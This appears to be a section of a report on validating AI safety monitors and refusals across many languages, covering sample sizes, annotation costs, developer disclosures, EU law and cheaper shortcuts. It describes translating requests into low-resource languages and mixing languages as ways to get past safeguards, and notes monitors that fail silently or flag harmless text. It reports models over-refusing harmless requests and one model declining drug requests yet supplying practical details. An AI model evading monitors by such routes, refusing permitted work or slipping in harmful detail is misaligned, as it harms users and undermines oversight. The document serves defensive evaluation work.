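With recall near 80% and a margin of 5 points, *n* is 246. Adding the 300 harmless prompts gives 546 per language, or 27,300 for 50 languages. If two people label each prompt, that requires 54,600 judgments. A developer who also wants to choose a threshold needs a separate set of prompts for that, because a monitor tends to score better on the prompts used to choose its threshold than on new ones.

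Testing two languages with a separate set of 246 harmful prompts in each gives only a coarse comparison, because the difference in recall is uncertain by about 7 points either way. The estimate also combines all types of harm. Anthropic tests 16 policy areas, and measuring recall to within 5 points in each of them would take 3,936 harmful prompts per language. Measuring false positives on hard negatives takes another set of prompts. The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, and estimating a rate like that to within 3 points takes about 270 prompts.

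The false-positive test can cost less than the formula gives if the developer already has many users in the language. Only flagged requests can be false alarms, so the developer can run the monitor on 3,000 logged requests and have people check only the flagged ones, provided that privacy rules allow it. This method can't measure recall, because the missed attacks are among the requests that nobody checks. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 246,000 requests to find 246 harmful ones, so it is usually cheaper to have people write the harmful requests.

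### What the prompts cost

Mustafa and Wu report that professional transcreators earned $19 to $54 an hour working on RTP-LX, a toxicity benchmark in 28 languages. Transcreators adapt a text to local usage instead of translating it word for word. If each judgment takes two minutes, it costs $0.63 to $1.80. The table applies the same wages to the other tasks, using assumed times.

| Task | Time per item | One language | 50 languages | How often |
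|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write or adapt 546 prompts | 10 minutes | $1,700–4,900 | $86,000–246,000 | Once |
| Label each prompt twice | 2 minutes | $700–2,000 | $35,000–98,000 | Once |
| Run the prompts through a model | – | $45 | $2,250 | Every new model |
| Judge each answer twice | 4 minutes | $1,400–3,900 | $69,000–197,000 | Every new model |

The first two rows total between $121,000 and $344,000 for 50 languages. If writing a prompt takes 20 minutes instead of ten, the total rises to between $207,000 and $590,000, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

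The recurring costs of validation depend on what the monitor reads. A guard model or probe that screens requests can be retested on the same labelled prompts, so checking a new version takes only computing time. Validating a guard that screens answers, or testing the model's own refusals, requires new judgments because each new model writes new answers. An automatic judge can do most of this work, but people still have to check a sample of its verdicts in each language. The prompts also go out of date as slang changes and attackers find new methods.

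Computing costs little by comparison. The third row assumes 300 tokens per prompt and 2,000 per answer, at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Languages whose words break into many tokens cost more, and Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research that found costs up to 5.6 times higher for some scripts. Even if every language were that expensive, one run in 50 languages would cost about $12,600.

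An estimate based on wages alone leaves out the cost of recruiting and managing annotators and settling disagreements between them. AfriHate, the hate-speech collection in 15 African languages, required more than 20 institutions and outside funding, but it has about 75,000 items, many more than a basic test would need. BengaliMoralBench is closer to the size of a basic test, with 3,000 items written by 30 Bengali speakers. At the same 100 items per person, a developer would need five or six writers per language for a basic test.

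A large group of writers may still represent a language poorly. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 native Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of them came from Egypt. A monitor could do well on such a test but still do badly on Moroccan Arabic. The wage figures come from languages in which professional transcreators were available. In a language with few professional translators, the developer may have to train people first.

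### What developers publish

Anthropic's recent safety tests cover the same seven languages as its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, and none of those languages is low-resource. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives a model) and to 99.53% with the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product. The model refused 0.34% of harmless requests with that system prompt and none without it.

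All four figures combine the seven languages, so a weak result in one language might not show. With equal numbers of prompts per language, for example, an overall rate of 94.67% could mean about 97.1% in six languages and 80% in the seventh. There is no sign that this happened, and the summary of the Mythos Preview report described the differences between these languages as minimal.

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did almost 2 points worse than Claude Opus 5, and a breakdown by subject showed that most of the gap came from requests about illegal drugs. The model often declined the explicit request but then gave practical details as harm-reduction advice. A developer who saw only the overall rate would not know which subject or language the failures came from.

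Anthropic also ran the tests without the real-time probes and offline monitoring it uses in production. The figures therefore measure the model's own behaviour. They don't measure how often the probes catch a harmful request or raise a false alarm in any of the seven languages.

OpenAI takes a similar approach but gives less information about languages. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes refusal tests built from difficult production conversations, and jailbreak tests written by other models. The text of these sections doesn't name any languages. The production conversations may well include many, but a reader can't tell which ones or how many. OpenAI, too, ran these tests without its production safeguards, such as classifiers. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, groups its safety tests in the same way, under headings such as jailbreaks, health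 and users under 18.

The most detailed published evidence on a Google production monitor is Kramár and colleagues' account of the Gemini probes, which reports no test of how the probes perform when the language changes.

Lucas and colleagues add that developers don't routinely list the languages a model supports. Without a list, a user can't tell whether a missing result means the developer didn't test the language, tested it but didn't publish the result, or never intended the model to be used in it.

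### Joint tests and legal duties

Governments have tested low-resource languages that the company reports leave out. Singapore's AI safety institute led an exercise in which members of the international network of AI safety institutes tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and a language model graded the answers.

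The institutes found that both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic grader varied by language and type of harm. If the prompts were spread evenly, each language had about 600, close to the 546 in the calculation above. Each type of harm would then have about 120 prompts per language, enough to estimate a rate near 80% to within 7 percentage points. The exercise shows that a test of this size is practical in ten languages, but it tested the models' own safeguards, so it can't replace a test of separate guards or probes.

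#### The Digital Services Act

The closest thing to a legal requirement to validate in each language is Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services. It requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation for each official language of the member states.

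This covers some languages with little data, such as Irish and Maltese, which are in the same resource class as Zulu and Lao in Joshi and colleagues' scheme. It doesn't cover Amharic or Somali, even for EU residents who write in them.

The article doesn't require separate figures for recall and the false-positive rate, and accuracy alone is a poor measure when harm is rare. If 1% of posts in Maltese break the rules, a classifier that flags nothing is 99% accurate. A platform could report almost the same accuracy in Maltese and English while catching most harmful posts in English and none in Maltese.

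#### The AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate those models, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce the risks. The article names no languages. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet these duties, is organised around risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

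A developer could reasonably read a duty to test jailbreaks as covering languages other than English, since translation is a well-known way to get around safeguards. But Article 55 doesn't specify which languages would be enough.

Some laws require platforms to use monitors. Freedom House, a group that tracks political rights, counted at least 22 countries that require or encourage automated removal of speech their governments disfavour, according to Lucas and colleagues. Such a rule may push a platform to run a classifier in a language before anyone knows how often it flags harmless posts, and these false positives can amount to censorship of people who use that language.

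### The case for validating every language

English results can't be used to predict whether a monitor will flag too much or too little in another language. ShieldGemma 9B misses most harmful prompts in Burmese, while Llama Guard 4 12B flags nearly half of harmless ones in Tamil, so no single correction to the English threshold would help both. Mustafa and Wu describe a similar split within one model. In the LinguaSafe benchmark, Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it also more often treated harmless requests in those languages as harmful.

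A language's resource class doesn't reliably predict how well a guard will perform either. In RabakBench, a test based on language use in Singapore, AWS Bedrock Guardrails had an F1 of 66.50% on Singlish, the local English-based creole, but only 0.06% on Chinese, which has far more data. An F1 that low means the guard caught almost none of the harmful Chinese text. WildGuard, which was developed and evaluated in English, scored 78.89% on Singlish and 2.32% on Tamil. People in Singapore use both languages on the same platforms, so a platform's overall score could look acceptable while its Tamil speakers had almost no protection.

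The second argument is fairness. Lucas and colleagues argue that speakers of low-resource languages get more harmful answers and fewer useful ones. They want developers to report, for each language, the share of attacks that succeed and the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses, with fluent speakers checking the results. They also want developers to publish the gap between each language and English, and the largest of these gaps. An average over languages would let good results for many speakers offset very bad results for a few.

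Their main evidence for the size of the problem is older than their argument suggests. It comes from a 2024 study of GPT-4, in which harmful answers rose from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages, and they acknowledge that it needs replication. Newer commercial models vary much more, and some refuse least often in English. This weakens the claim that low-resource languages always fare worse. It also gives developers more reason to test, because they can no longer assume which languages are weak.

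#### Differences within a language

Even a test in every language would miss some groups of users, because accuracy also varies by dialect. Lucas and colleagues tested 20 guard classifiers on harmful content in 50 English dialects. Without extra training or examples, accuracy averaged 82.8% in Standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects. It was lowest in White Zimbabwean English, at 27.2 points below Standard American English. Training on dialects raised accuracy to 97.4% and almost eliminated the average gap, but the guards still missed more harmful content in six dialects, by about 6 points.

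The researchers take the remaining gap as evidence that later training can't fully make up for what a model didn't learn at the start. For validation, the gap more directly shows that "English" on a test report may cover only one kind of English, and the same is true of other languages. IndoSafety found that models which seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers at much higher rates in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. A test with all 546 prompts written in formal Indonesian will miss these failures.

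#### How far the argument goes

Testing every language is impractical. At 546 prompts each, the 7,139 languages that Lucas and colleagues count would need 3.9 million prompts. Many of these languages have almost no written data, and a model that can't write a useful answer in a language can do little harm in it. Lucas and colleagues propose testing about 20 to 25 languages, with at least two from each of Joshi and colleagues' six classes and a variety of regions and scripts. They want developers to document the languages in which a system falls short.

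The practical dispute is therefore about which languages a developer can leave out of validation, and the answer depends on whom the monitor is meant to stop. An attacker can pick any language the model understands, so one weak language exposes the whole system, however few people speak it. A developer worried about weapons might start with the languages in which the model is capable but rarely refuses harmful requests. False alarms matter most in languages with many ordinary users, so a developer worried about fairness might start with the languages its users write most.

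### Cheaper routes

#### Testing a sample of languages

A developer can group similar languages and test one or two from each group. CREST used a similar idea to choose training languages for a guard. Testing 25 languages instead of 50 would halve the one-off cost to between $60,000 and $172,000.

Testing a sample of languages often shows that a monitor has a problem without finding every language affected. Suppose a monitor fails in five of 50 languages and the developer tests 25 chosen at random. The chance of missing all five is only 2.5%, but on average half of them will go untested. If the monitor fails in just one language, the chance of missing it is 50%.

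Choosing languages by similarity would improve these odds if failure in one language made failure in similar languages more likely, but the evidence for this is weak. Aziz and colleagues found no stable pattern by family or script, and compliance with harmful requests varied widely among the low-resource languages that Ivanova tested. Two languages per class can't represent that much variation. Testing a sample is therefore more useful for deciding whether to test more languages than for approving untested ones.

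#### Using a larger monitor

Larger agent guards tended to lose less recall when the language of the request changed, and the strongest guard's recall barely changed. A developer might therefore pay for a better monitor instead of testing a weaker one in 50 languages.

This moves the cost from a single test to every request. If the monitor reads 500 tokens per request at $8 per million tokens, a million requests cost $4,000. At a million requests a day, the bill would exceed the one-off cost of the prompts within one to three months. A developer running its own model would pay less than the list price, but the cost would still grow with use.

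The developer would also have to trust that the monitor understands the language. LinguaGuardBench doesn't show that it does, because the benchmark's strongest guard didn't need the user's request. In UbuntuGuard, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard handled translated policies worse than the smaller one. A larger monitor is less likely to fail, but the developer still has to run a small test to find out whether it does.

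#### Translating first

Translating requests into English nearly closed the gap in confidence gates but gave mixed results for toxic text.

Lucas and colleagues object that translation adds delay and cost, removes cultural context, and makes English the standard by which all other languages are judged. They also point out that translated text has simpler grammar than natural writing and unusual word combinations. An English monitor may never have been trained on text like it. These are good reasons to test the translator and the monitor together.

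Their objection that translation can itself become a route for attacks is weaker. They cite the 2023 study in which attackers translated English requests into languages such as Zulu to get past GPT-4. Translating those requests into English would tend to undo the attack, because it turns them back into something like the originals. An attacker could still look for wording that the translator gets wrong, but the study doesn't test this.

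The savings from translating first are also smaller than they seem. Translation errors differ by language, so the developer still needs labelled harmful prompts in each one to measure how many become harmless when translated into English. Those prompts cost the same as before. The developer saves only the cost of training a new monitor, though that may be the larger expense.

#### Limiting the supported languages

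A developer can publish a list of the languages it has tested and promise nothing about the rest. This is the cheapest option, and it gives users and business customers information they now often lack. It also limits the number of languages the developer has to validate, since it can add each new one after its monitor passes the test in that language.

A list of languages doesn't stop anyone from writing in another one. A model that learned some Hausa from web pages will still answer in Hausa, and a guard never tested in Hausa will still score each request. If the guard doesn't recognise harmful text, as the near-zero F1 in Chinese shows can happen, it lets the text through without any warning, and the log looks the same as if every request had been harmless.

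To enforce the list, the system has to detect the language and then refuse the request, translate it or send it to a person. Refusing would deny the service to people who may speak no other language, even when their questions are harmless. Detection is least reliable for short messages, closely related languages and text that mixes several languages. Mustafa and Wu cite an experiment in which mixing languages within a sentence made attacks 46.7% more successful than attacks in English alone, and mixtures that included lower-resource languages were the most successful. A message that is half English and half Hausa might be classified as English, and the monitor would then apply the English threshold to it.
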